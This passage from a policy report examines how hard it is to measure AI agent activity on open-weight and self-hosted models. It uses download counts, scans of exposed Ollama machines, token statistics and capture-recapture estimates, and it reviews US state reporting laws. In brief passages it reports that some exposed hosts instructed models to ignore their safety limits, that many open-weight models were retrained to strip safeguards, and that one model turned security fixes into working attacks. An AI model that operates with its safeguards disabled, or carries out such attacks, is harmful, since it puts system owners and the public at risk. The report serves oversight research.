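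*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that after release, a developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. The framework reflects a developer's perspective because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, helped write it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that anyone with a copy of the model can build it into an agent with tools without the developer's knowledge. A developer could supply monitoring software with the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can trivially disable tools released this way.

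Routers and inference hosts receive nothing either. A website still receives any requests the agent sends it, though it may not recognise that they come from an agent. If the agent works only on local files, only the person or organisation running it has records of its activity. A reporting duty on large deployers could cover a bank that runs agents on its own servers, because the duty need not depend on where the model runs. No duty considered so far would cover individuals and small organisations that self-host.

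### Why downloads are a poor measure of use

Download counts are the obvious substitute for usage data. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, which counts any request for a model's files as a download. Like the download counts for agent tools, these figures can understate or overstate use. Lambert and Brand note that cloud companies may keep their own copies of popular models, while bots and automated software tests inflate the counts, especially for small models.

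A company that downloads a model once adds one to the download count, even if its agents make a million tool calls with that model. A programmer whose test system downloads a tiny model after each of 50 code changes a day adds more than 18,000 in a year, possibly without running any agents.

Meta's Llama models show how far download counts can diverge from usage on OpenRouter. Llama's download count rose by about 152 million between September 2025 and March 2026, yet by January 2026 no Llama model was among the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter. People may have been running Llama on their own machines, or automated systems may have been downloading it routinely, but the download count doesn't distinguish between the two.

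Lambert and Brand nevertheless find that downloads correlate strongly with the other available usage data and show the same broad trends, such as the rise of Chinese models. Download counts can help a regulator see which models are becoming more widely used, but the regulator can't convert them into numbers of sessions or tool calls.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counted downloads using Hugging Face's internal records, which remove duplicates and are more precise than the public figures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that sites offering models for download could publish regular reports on adoption, since the developers of open models are poorly placed to track it. Even a perfect report of this kind would not cover what happens after a model is downloaded.

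### The scan of exposed Ollama machines

Researchers can also look for machines running open-weight models. Many people run them with Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. It has no built-in password check, so a stranger who finds an open machine can ask which models it has. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some common installation methods and tutorials can open it this way, so some owners may not realise that their machines are open.

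*Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes a search for these machines by SentinelLABS, a security research group, and Censys, which scans the internet. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries. ("Host" here means a machine at an internet address, not a company that sells access to models.) Most hosts appeared only briefly, and 36% appeared just once. A persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations.

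By one classification, 32% of the hosts were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, and another 32% were on telecom and home networks. More than 48% advertised tool calling. About 5,000 hosts were highly capable and steadily available, and these were reachable 87% of the time on average. At least 201 hosts gave the model standard instructions to ignore its safety limits.

SentinelLABS could not determine the network type of 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method, and describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. The share of owners that a regulator could not name from the scan alone is probably much higher, because knowing that a machine uses home broadband doesn't reveal whose home it is in. In the data collected by Xu and colleagues, 57% of addresses had no registered name that might hint at the owner. The internet provider would usually know its customer,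 but a regulator would need legal authority to ask.

### What the scan does not show

The 48% figure counts hosts that advertise tool calling, whether or not anyone uses it, so it does not measure how many were running agents. It could include someone who installed a recent model just to chat with it. It could also miss an agent whose scaffold reads commands from ordinary text, since that agent can run on a host that does not advertise tool calling.

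The total is also a poor measure of how many machines were available at any one time. Xu and colleagues scanned for Ollama on 362 days between February 2025 and February 2026 and found 152,137 addresses overall, but about 13,000 on an average day. Half the addresses were visible for five days or fewer. Because home and cloud addresses can change, the total may also count one machine several times.

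Some of the apparent hosts are decoys that security companies set up to study attackers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts in a one-day snapshot. Removing those that offered an implausible number of other services, which are probably decoys, left 10,600. Censys then sent two short questions to the models on those hosts, and about 1,500 hosts answered at least one. The others may have been too slow to reply, so 1,500 is a low estimate of how many worked. *Silent Brothers* does not mention removing decoys.

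| Count | Period | Hosts found | Narrower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 in total | About 23,000 in the persistent core |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100 | 10,600 without probable decoys; 1,500 answered a question |
| Xu and colleagues | 362 days to February 2026 | 152,137 in total | About 13,000 on an average day |

All three counts leave out machines that cannot be reached from the internet. A scan cannot detect a laptop running Ollama with its default settings or a server behind a company's firewall. Xu and colleagues also checked only Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel on which a program listens), while Censys found more than a quarter of its hosts on other ports. Ollama is one of several programs for running open-weight models, and Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results to the others.

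The scans therefore cover an unusual group of deployers, those who opened their machines deliberately or by mistake. They would miss a hospital or a criminal with good security. Nobody knows what fraction of owners leave their machines open, so the number of exposed machines can't be used to estimate the number of private ones.

Exposure also makes it harder to tell whose activity a host is carrying out. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can run their own work on these machines for free while the owners pay for the electricity. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a separate study, ran four decoys for 84 days and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most were automated attempts to identify the machines, but some visitors tried to use tools as an agent would. An owner who had to report on a hijacked machine might say in good faith that it ran no agents, not knowing that an attacker had run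 some.

### The governance inversion

SentinelLABS concludes from the scan that open-weight models create a "governance inversion". Responsibility for running the models is spread across thousands of homes and server rooms, but the users all depend on models from a small number of laboratories. Rules for technology often assume the opposite, that a few companies run a service and can answer for it while many suppliers contribute to it. In the scan, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families however the researchers weighted the data, and 48% of hosts used the same format for compressing a model.

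This means that the people who have usage data are hard for a regulator to find, and the organisations it can easily find have none. A laboratory could still report its model's capabilities and safeguards before anyone downloads it. SentinelLABS argues that release decisions therefore matter more, as do ways to disclose flaws and coordinate responses to misuse.

The argument is right about the people who run these models but may overstate how few organisations supply them. Xu and colleagues recorded 26,087 different model names. A small DeepSeek model was the second most common, with 3.9% of model observations, yet the DeepSeek family had only 1.7%. Many DeepSeek models must therefore have been counted in other families, so a family label does not always identify the laboratory that produced the final version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that people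 have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The original laboratory's report would not describe how those versions behave.

Some of the people running the models can also be reached through their hosting companies. In the scans by Xu and colleagues, ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of observations. Those companies could warn customers whose machines are exposed, but they still would not know what the agents on those machines were doing.

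### Two views of private use

One view is that private use should stay unreported, because a model running on someone's own computer is just software, and nobody has to tell the government what they do with a spreadsheet or a database there. People often choose local models to keep their data private. The reasons Tse and colleagues list for local use include sensitive records that must stay on the premises and a lack of reliable internet. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without any signal.

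Enforcement would also be intrusive, because checking individuals' reports would require a government to inspect private computers or mandate software that reports what their owners do. Chan and colleagues suggest that seeing how businesses use agents may matter more than seeing how individuals do. Under this approach, researchers would study personal use through voluntary surveys and scans, and accept rough answers.

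Surveys could fill some of the gaps that scans leave. A hospital with servers that scans cannot reach could still report how many agents it runs and who approves their actions. But people using agents for crime would not answer truthfully, and a random sample would include so few of them that even honest answers would reveal little.

The opposing view is that if all use of models through commercial services is reported and use on private hardware is not, the users with the most to hide have a reason to move to private hardware. They would also escape the monitoring and account bans that a hosted service can impose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, in which Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cybersecurity and biology tasks it received. According to The Decoder, the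 UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls open-weight models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" but also values that private users send no data back to a provider.

The two views are partly about different users. The first is about the ordinary majority, whose volume of use matters to official statistics, while the second is about a small minority who could do serious damage without adding noticeably to any total. How much either group matters depends on what downloaded models can do.

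### How far open-weight models lag behind

In 2024, Chan and colleagues assumed that companies serving agents to users would account for a substantial fraction of agent activity, even if not all of it. They reasoned that the most capable models were available only through such companies, and that using a company's service could be more convenient than running a system oneself.

The first reason has become much weaker. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how many days open-weight models took to match earlier scores by the best closed models. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that Kimi had scored 55 on one general index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison called it the first time an open-weight model,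 or one about to become open-weight, had scored so well against the leaders.

The gap is larger in some areas and on some kinds of test. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a series by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a longer lag on those with private questions. This may be because developers of open models tune them to do well on public tests.

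| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability index | Four months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Four to seven months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task an agent can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Six to seven months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General benchmark scores | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 177 days (Ergo) |
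| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 17 benchmarks | Four to six months on public tests; eight to ten on private ones |

A lag of three to seven months matters little to someone whose task the best closed models could already do in the spring. It matters more when attackers compete with defenders, because defenders with newer closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before equally capable open-weight models arrive. Even then, the fixes have to reach users in time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates.

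The second reason, convenience, has held up better. The short lags apply to the strongest open-weight models, and Tse and colleagues say that running and modifying the largest of these takes substantial computing power and expertise. They expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Exposed machines mostly run much smaller models. In Censys's snapshot, about 87% of the running models took up 10 gigabytes or less, and about one in 300 took up more than 100. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often had 135 million parameters and a 271-megabyte file.

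Private use therefore probably includes many weak systems and far fewer strong ones. The count of exposed machines gives an idea of the weak group, and the lag figures describe what the strong group could do, so together they don't imply that 175,000 machines are running models three months behind the frontier. But a powerful group that buys its own servers could run such a model without appearing in either set of data.

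### Job postings and open-weight agents

A labour-market study by Borri and colleagues gives some support to the view that leaving out open-weight models does little harm to economic statistics. They estimated each listed American company's exposure to agents from how closely its share price followed weekly growth in agentic tokens on OpenRouter, after allowing for movements in the whole market. They then compared each company's exposure just before the release of Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025 with later growth in job postings.

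The researchers calculated exposure separately for closed and open-weight models. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure to closed-weight agents had about 4.7% lower growth in postings over the next six months. For open-weight agents, growth was 0.2% higher, which was not statistically significant. After nine months, growth was 4.3% lower for closed-weight agents and 0.2% higher for open-weight agents. These estimates adjust for differences in industry and company characteristics.

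The data in this study cover hosted models that customers reached through OpenRouter and include no self-hosted use. A company that ran agents on its own servers would add nothing to OpenRouter's totals, however many jobs the agents affected. If private use resembled the open-weight use in the study, a government could leave it out and still see most of the link between agents and hiring, but that is a large assumption.

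The difference between the two kinds of model is also less certain than the estimates suggest. The 95% ranges, calculated from the published test statistics, run from about 2.5% lower growth to 2.9% higher for open-weight exposure, and from about 7.7% lower to 1.6% lower for closed-weight exposure. They overlap slightly, and Borri and colleagues estimated the two effects in separate regressions. Share prices may also respond more to well-known closed products than to open-weight models that are just as useful to the companies running them.

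Another limitation is that the study measured exposure before agents were in heavy use. OpenRouter handled about 200 times as many agentic tokens in September 2026 as in September 2025, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. The result is evidence about the jobs that companies advertised after the autumn of 2025 and has no bearing on whether somebody could use a private agent to break into a hospital.

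### Whether reporting drives people to self-host

No published study appears to measure whether reporting or monitoring causes people to self-host, so the claim that risky users will move to private hardware is still a prediction. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that malicious users would move, but don't estimate how many.

The available trends do not show a general move away from hosted services. The number of exposed Ollama addresses grew by 53% between February 2025 and February 2026, while monthly tokens on OpenRouter grew almost fourteenfold over roughly the same period. These figures cannot rule out a small but important shift, because addresses and tokens are not directly comparable and the people most concerned about monitoring would keep their machines off the public internet.

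The size of any shift would probably depend on what the duty required. Many hosted services already check for misuse and ban accounts, so criminals already have a reason to leave. A monthly table of totals would add little to that incentive because it would not identify anyone. Requiring companies to verify every customer's identity would be a stronger incentive. Businesses with trade secrets might also leave if the duty let outsiders examine samples of their text, though a no-retention contract could reassure some of them without the cost of buying servers.

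Researchers could test this when a large provider changes its rules on monitoring or data retention, by comparing how many customers left before and after the change with the numbers leaving similar providers that kept their rules. The providers' records would not show where customers had gone, so the researchers would also need to survey a sample of them. Criminals would be the least likely to reply, so the results would be more useful for predicting how businesses respond than how criminals do.

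A regulator that sees only model developers' reports could misread them. Suppose developers report 1,000 dangerous sessions one year and 500 the next. Half the users responsible may have given up, or they may have moved to private hardware, where nobody reports what they do. Attack reports from websites and other victims would help the regulator tell which happened, because attacks should fall if the users gave up but not if they moved.

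## How large the unobserved share might be

A regulator that relies on developers' reports needs to know roughly how much agent activity those reports leave out. If they miss 5%, the gap hardly matters for economic statistics, but if they miss 60%, they cover only a minority of that activity. Nobody has measured this share, but published figures put some limits on parts of it.

### Five parts of agent activity

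Each tool call belongs to one of five parts, depending on whose model requested it and where that model ran. Each letter stands for one part's share of all agent activity, so the letters add up to 1.

| Part | Share | Example | What the model's developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party products | *P* | Claude Code calling Claude directly | Whole sessions |
| Closed models in other companies' scaffolds | *A* | A travel firm's agent that uses Anthropic's API | The text of separate calls |
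| Closed models resold by cloud companies | *C* | The same agent using Claude on a cloud company's own service | No text |
| Hosted open-weight models | *H* | An agent using a DeepSeek model on an inference host | Nothing, unless the developer is also the host |
| Self-hosted models | *S* | The local model in the bug-fixing example | Nothing |

The fourth part needs one more quantity, because some developers of open-weight models also sell access to them. Let *k* be the fraction of hosted open-weight activity that runs on the developer's own servers and that the reporting duty covers. A duty on model developers alone would then see

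- fully: *P*
- partly: *A* + *kH*
- not at all: *C* + (1 − *k*)*H* + *S*.

This account of what developers can report is generous because it assumes that they include non-interactive runs, which their published studies mostly leave out, and that no customer's contract bars them from keeping text. Wherever either assumption fails, some activity would move from "fully" to "partly" or from "partly" to "not at all".

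The unit has to be the tool call because calls within one session can differ in how visible they are. In the bug-fixing example, a developer-only duty would partly cover 18 of the 30 tool calls and miss the other 12. If the regulator counted sessions instead, it would record one partly covered session and couldn't tell that two-fifths of the calls were missing.

### How other parties' reports narrow the range

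In a hypothetical country, developers report 700 million tool calls a day: 400 million from their own products, 200 million from closed models in other companies' scaffolds, and 100 million from open-weight models on their own servers. These reports alone put no limit on the missing share, because they would be the same however many calls agents made elsewhere. If agents made another 300 million calls elsewhere, the reports would miss 30% of the total, and if they made another 2.1 billion, the reports would miss 75%.

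Now suppose cloud companies report 150 million calls to resold closed models, and independent hosts report 150 million to open-weight ones. The known total is 1 billion, and developers missed at least 300 million, or 30%. The upper limit still depends on self-hosted agents, which none of these companies can count. If the regulator could show that self-hosted agents made no more than 100 million calls, the missing share would be at most 400 million out of 1.1 billion, or 36%. In general,

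*M* ÷ (*D* + *M*) ≤ share missed ≤ (*M* + *L*) ÷ (*D* + *M* + *L*),

where *D* is the number of calls developers report, *M* is the number that only clouds and hosts report, and *L* is the largest plausible number of self-hosted calls. More reports from intermediaries raise the lower limit, but only evidence about private hardware can set an upper one.

The range also depends on which developers the law covers. If the open-weight developers were abroad and did not report, their 100 million calls would move from *D* to *M*, and the range would become 40% to 45%. In this example, their missing reports would affect the unobserved share about as much as all the uncertainty over self-hosting.

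No published source appears to give a worldwide count of tool calls for any of the five parts. The available totals are mostly in tokens, and they cover all uses of AI, not just agents.

### Estimates of the world total

In their study of stock returns, Borri and colleagues estimate that the world used 5 to 7 quadrillion tokens a month in spring 2026. They start from Google's announcement in May that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion a month and add an allowance for the other major providers. That would make Google's share between 46% and 64%. OpenRouter was then handling about 100 trillion tokens a month, or 1.4% to 2% of the estimated total.

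Figures from China suggest that this total is too low. CCID, a research institute under China's industry ministry, put national use at more than 175 trillion tokens a day as of June 2026, or about 5.3 quadrillion a month, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, another state institute, estimated about 500 trillion a day for the same month, or 15 quadrillion a month, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026).

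*激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？*, an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), describes the lower figure as the core volume that officials monitor and the higher one as an estimate that covers more of the industry. If both are right and count tokens in the same way, official monitoring missed about 65% of the country's use.

The same site gives 140 trillion a day for March, or about 4.3 quadrillion for the month. Adding Google's 3.2 quadrillion makes 7.5 quadrillion, which exceeds the top of Borri and colleagues' range even without counting OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else. Their estimate therefore probably leaves out most Chinese use, unless the Chinese institutes count something that Google does not.

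| What the figure covers | Period | Tokens a month |
|---|---|---|
| World, by Borri and colleagues | Spring 2026 | 5 to 7 quadrillion |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion |
| China, volume that officials monitor | June 2026 | 5.3 quadrillion |
| China, wider estimate | June 2026 | 15 quadrillion |
| OpenRouter | May 2026 | 0.12 quadrillion |
| OpenRouter | September 2026 (first 27 days) | 0.48 quadrillion |

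If the 5 to 7 quadrillion covers only the rest of the world, adding China gives 10 to 22 quadrillion for June, and China's share would be 43% to 75%. An American or European law might not reach the Chinese companies that serve this market, so limits on national jurisdiction could leave more activity unreported than self-hosting does. But for most purposes, a national regulator would care about agents that its own residents run or that act on its own country's systems, and these totals don't count those agents separately.

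Newer world totals are scarce. *AI token demand shattering forecasts*, from the investment research site I/O Fund, puts the rate at 11 quadrillion tokens a month in mid-2026, about twice the 5.6 quadrillion that Goldman Sachs had estimated in May. An investment site's running estimate is weaker evidence than a company's disclosure, but this one falls inside the range above.

OpenRouter's growth is a poor guide to growth in global token use. Its volume roughly quadrupled between May and September, and EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts it at 790 trillion tokens for October. If OpenRouter still had 2% of the world total in September, that total would have been about 24 quadrillion tokens a month. But Google's API traffic rose by only 40% in three months, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*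 (2026). If use outside China had grown by 40% from Borri and colleagues' estimate, it would have reached 7 to 10 quadrillion, and OpenRouter's share would have been roughly 5% to 8%. Borri and colleagues' labour-market study, published in November, still gives about 2%.

### Why Google's total says little about agents

Google is the largest single item in the world estimate, but its token total doesn't show how many agents people run, because it includes tokens from all of Google's AI products and interfaces. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued that an earlier total mostly reflected computing effort, not real usage. For example, a model that reasons at length before giving a one-line answer adds many tokens for a single question.

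Google's API figures roughly indicate how much of the total comes from its own products. The API handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.4 quadrillion a month. Before the 40% rise, it would have handled about 1 quadrillion a month, roughly 30% of the 3.2 quadrillion that Google announced in May. The other 70% presumably came mostly from Google's own services, such as the summaries it adds to search results. Some of these services may use agents, and some API traffic is ordinary chat, so the API's share doesn't measure agent use either.

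The number of tokens used per task also varies widely. According to 观察者网, a simple question takes about 1,000 tokens, while a coding agent that runs for a day can use 7 million. At those rates, 3.2 quadrillion tokens could be 3.2 trillion simple questions or about 460 million days of work by coding agents.

One router's data suggest that Google's models have a much smaller share of coding-agent use than of AI use generally. Vercel, a web hosting company, publishes monthly statistics on its router, AI Gateway. According to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), Google's models handled 24% of the gateway's tokens in June 2026, including 57% of personal-assistant tokens but less than 2% of coding-agent tokens. The gateway's customers are not typical of Google's, so the 2% can't be applied to Google's total.

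This leaves a wide range. If 5% of Google's tokens in May came from agents, that would be 0.16 quadrillion a month, and if half did, it would be 1.6 quadrillion. The difference is about three times the number of tokens OpenRouter handled in the first 27 days of September.

### Why a router's open-weight share cannot be scaled up

Open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year earlier, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). The figure covers only one router, and the share could be quite different in the rest of the world's traffic, so it does not establish that developers of closed models now see only about a fifth of AI use.

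Suppose OpenRouter handles 8% of the world's tokens, which is a generous estimate. Its open-weight traffic would then make up 6% of the world total. The worldwide open-weight share could be anywhere from 6%, if nobody else used open-weight models, to 98%, if everyone else used only open-weight models.

The rest of the traffic probably differs from router traffic, since routers mainly attract software developers and people who often switch models. People who use Google's AI through its search page never go through a router.

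Open-source models' share of a router's tokens can be much larger than their share of all AI processing. In 2025, *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, by the investor Tunguz, put them at 1% to 3% of all AI processing, based on companies' announcements and his own guesses about OpenAI and Anthropic. By late that year, open-source models had about a third of OpenRouter's tokens. Tunguz's figure was probably too low, because his list of companies was short and included no Chinese ones. Even so, applying OpenRouter's share to all AI processing could have given an answer ten times as large.

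Routers' shares also change too quickly to be a stable basis for a worldwide estimate. On Vercel's gateway, Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April 2026 to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Three-quarters of the teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July changed at least a tenth of their mix of models.

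Even an accurate open-weight share would differ from the share of use that developers cannot see, because some developers serve their own open-weight models. Vercel's token figures count four companies that do so on its gateway, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. They receive the requests and could report on them, so *k* could be close to 1 for this traffic. But all four are Chinese, and if a reporting duty did not cover them, *k* would be 0 and the regulator would see none of this traffic. The figures also leave out open-weight models from other developers, such as Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so they understate total open-weight use.

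### Tokens, dollars and requests

The open-weight share also depends heavily on whether it is measured by tokens, spending or customers. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for just under 4% of spending. Closed models therefore cost about ten times as much per token. About one in eight enterprise customers used an open-weight model in production, counting models from all developers.

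Vercel calculates spending from published list prices because some customers bring their own accounts with model companies. The 4% is therefore a share of the tokens' estimated cost at those prices, not of what customers paid. Big discounts on closed models would make the true share higher.

| Source and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
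| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Just under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73% to 78%, by week | Just over a quarter |

The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). *Vercel-Index* (heise online, 2026) reports that the token share in Vercel's index was above 70% by October. The share of spending more than tripled between June and August, so the gap between token share and spending share can change. Vercel attributes the July rise in spending share to two new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models and did work that customers had given to closed models.

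These figures cover all uses of AI. To identify agent use, OpenRouter now classifies each API key (the credential a customer's software uses to send requests) by signals such as the frequency of tool calls and the time between requests. In November, keys classified as agentic accounted for 79% of tokens, 54% of spending and 21% of requests. The classification does not measure how closely anyone supervises the activity.

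OpenRouter's introduction doesn't give the share of agentic tokens that went to open-weight models, but the published shares imply a minimum. In the week of 9 November, open-weight models had 73% of all tokens. If agentic keys had their monthly share of 79% that week, other keys had 21%. Even if those other keys used only open-weight models, agentic keys would have accounted for the remaining 52 percentage points of open-weight use. Open-weight models would therefore have handled at least about 66% of agentic tokens (52 out of 79).

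The same calculation gives much lower limits for spending. Open-weight models received about 26% of all spending, and agentic keys accounted for 54%. The other keys' 46% could have covered all the open-weight spending, so the open-weight share of agentic spending could be zero. If all the open-weight spending came from agentic keys, that share would be 48%. On this router, open-weight models therefore had at least two-thirds of agents' tokens but less than half of agents' spending.

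The best unit depends on what a regulator wants to know. Spending reasonably indicates how much customers value the work, so it may suit economic statistics. The number and type of tool calls matter more for assessing damage, because a cheap model can delete a database just as an expensive one can. Tokens are the easiest to obtain, but they give too much weight to long sessions. According to OpenRouter, the average agentic request in October contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a key it classified as human.

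### A ceiling for exposed machines

Self-hosted models don't appear in any of these token totals. The 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts that SentinelLABS and Censys found are one of the few groups of self-hosted machines that anyone has counted, and a generous assumption about their speed gives a ceiling on how much text they could produce. If every one of them generated 50 tokens a second without stopping for a 30-day month, the total would be

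175,108 × 50 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 23 trillion tokens.

That is under 5% of the 483 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled in the first 27 days of September. But most hosts appeared only briefly, so they did not all run at once. The persistent core of about 23,000 hosts would generate about 3 trillion tokens a month at the same speed, or 0.6% of OpenRouter's volume. Even these machines would not be busy all the time. SentinelLABS found that hosts on home and telecom networks stored more models than others but were less often running one, which suggests intermittent use.

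But the 5% compares different quantities, because the 23 trillion includes only tokens the hosts generate, while OpenRouter's total also includes input tokens. In October, input made up 99% of the tokens from agentic keys. If the exposed hosts ran agents with the same ratio, 23 trillion output tokens would come with more than 2 quadrillion input tokens, over four times OpenRouter's September volume. Processing input also takes machine time, so a host could not keep generating at full speed unless it had stored most of the repeated text. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on the hosts' output at the assumed speed, but not on the total number of tokens they process.

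The speed of 50 tokens a second is also a guess. It is plausible for one user running a small model on a good home computer, but a server with data-centre processors can answer many requests at once and generate text much faster. About a third of the hosts were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which offer such processors. At 500 tokens a second, the ceiling for written text would be 227 trillion tokens.

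Machines that a scan cannot reach are a larger omission. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's AI hardware is equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 processors. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's supply. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies or does work unrelated to language models. Still, if 100,000 H100s, or 0.5% of the total, each generated 1,000 tokens a second, they would produce about 260 trillion tokens a month, more than eleven times the original ceiling for all the exposed Ollama hosts.

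The 100,000 processors and their speed are invented, and nobody knows how much private hardware runs agents. The comparison shows only that hardware outside the leading labs could support far more self-hosted agent activity than the scans suggest. To bound the missing share, a regulator would need an upper limit on self-hosted activity, *L*, which cannot be obtained from the scans.

### Estimating hidden agents from two lists

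Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have not seen. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch more. If half of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the fish in the lake. Statisticians also use this method to estimate how many people are missing from official lists.

A regulator could try the same with agents. Suppose developers' reports list 5,000 agents, large websites list 2,000 that they recognised in the same month, and 1,000 agents are on both lists. Half of the agents on the websites' list also appear on the developers' list. If the websites' list is a fair sample, the developers' list includes about half of all agents, so there are about 10,000:

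5,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000.

The two lists together contain 6,000 different agents, which leaves about 4,000 on neither. Because the lists are so long, the margin of error from chance is only about 400 either way.

The estimate depends on matching agents correctly across the two lists. If the developers and the websites used different names for 200 of the shared agents, the regulator would find only 800 matches and estimate 12,500 agents. Reliable matching would require both lists to use the same agent identifier.

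The lists also have to be independent, meaning that being on one makes an agent no more or less likely to be on the other. A large company that reports carefully to the government may also sign its agents' web requests, so its agents would tend to be on both lists. That would increase the number of matches and make the estimate too low.

Self-hosted agents cause a more serious problem because they can never appear on the developers' list. Suppose the country has 6,000 of them in addition to the 10,000 agents in the example, for a total of 16,000. The websites recognise 20% of the original 10,000. The table shows what happens if the websites recognise 20%, 10% or none of the self-hosted agents. The developers' list and the number of matches are the same in all three cases.

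| Share of self-hosted agents that websites recognise | Agents on the websites' list | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,200 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 10% | 2,600 | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| 0% | 2,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 |

The method can therefore handle agents that are missing from one list, but only if the other list includes them at the same rate as other agents. This is unlikely for self-hosted agents, which often work on local files and may not carry an identifier when they do visit a website. In the last row, the 6,000 self-hosted agents appear in none of the counts, so the estimate is the same as if they did not exist. Its margin of sampling error would still be only about 400, although the estimate is 6,000 too low.

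The opposite error occurs if the second list consists mainly of agents that cannot appear on the first. Suppose the regulator replaced the websites' list with a scan of private machines running only open-weight models. No agent would be on both lists, so the formula would divide by zero. If a few agents matched because they also used a closed model, the estimate would be enormous regardless of the true total.

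A third list, for example from hosting companies, would let a statistician check whether some lists overlap more than chance predicts. This check would improve the estimate for agents that use commercial services, but an agent that runs on its owner's hardware and never contacts an outside service would be missing from all three lists.

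## Dividing the duty among several reporters

Self-hosted agents may leave records only with the people who run them, but most agents leave records with several organisations. A legislature therefore has to decide who should report and what each report must contain. American states have so far placed the duty on model developers. The European Union has divided its duties among more parties, but its log-keeping rules apply only to certain uses of AI.

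### Whom present law names

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

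Legislators considered a wider law that would have required operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers. The California Legislature (2025) listed this duty in its summary of the bill as of 2 September 2025, but not in its summary three days later. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day need further legislation.

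New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later. They use almost the same definitions as California. In both states, every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whatever its revenue. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, have additional duties such as publishing a safety framework. However, New York's attorney general can seek civil penalties for unreported incidents only from large developers, according to the text published by the State Senate.

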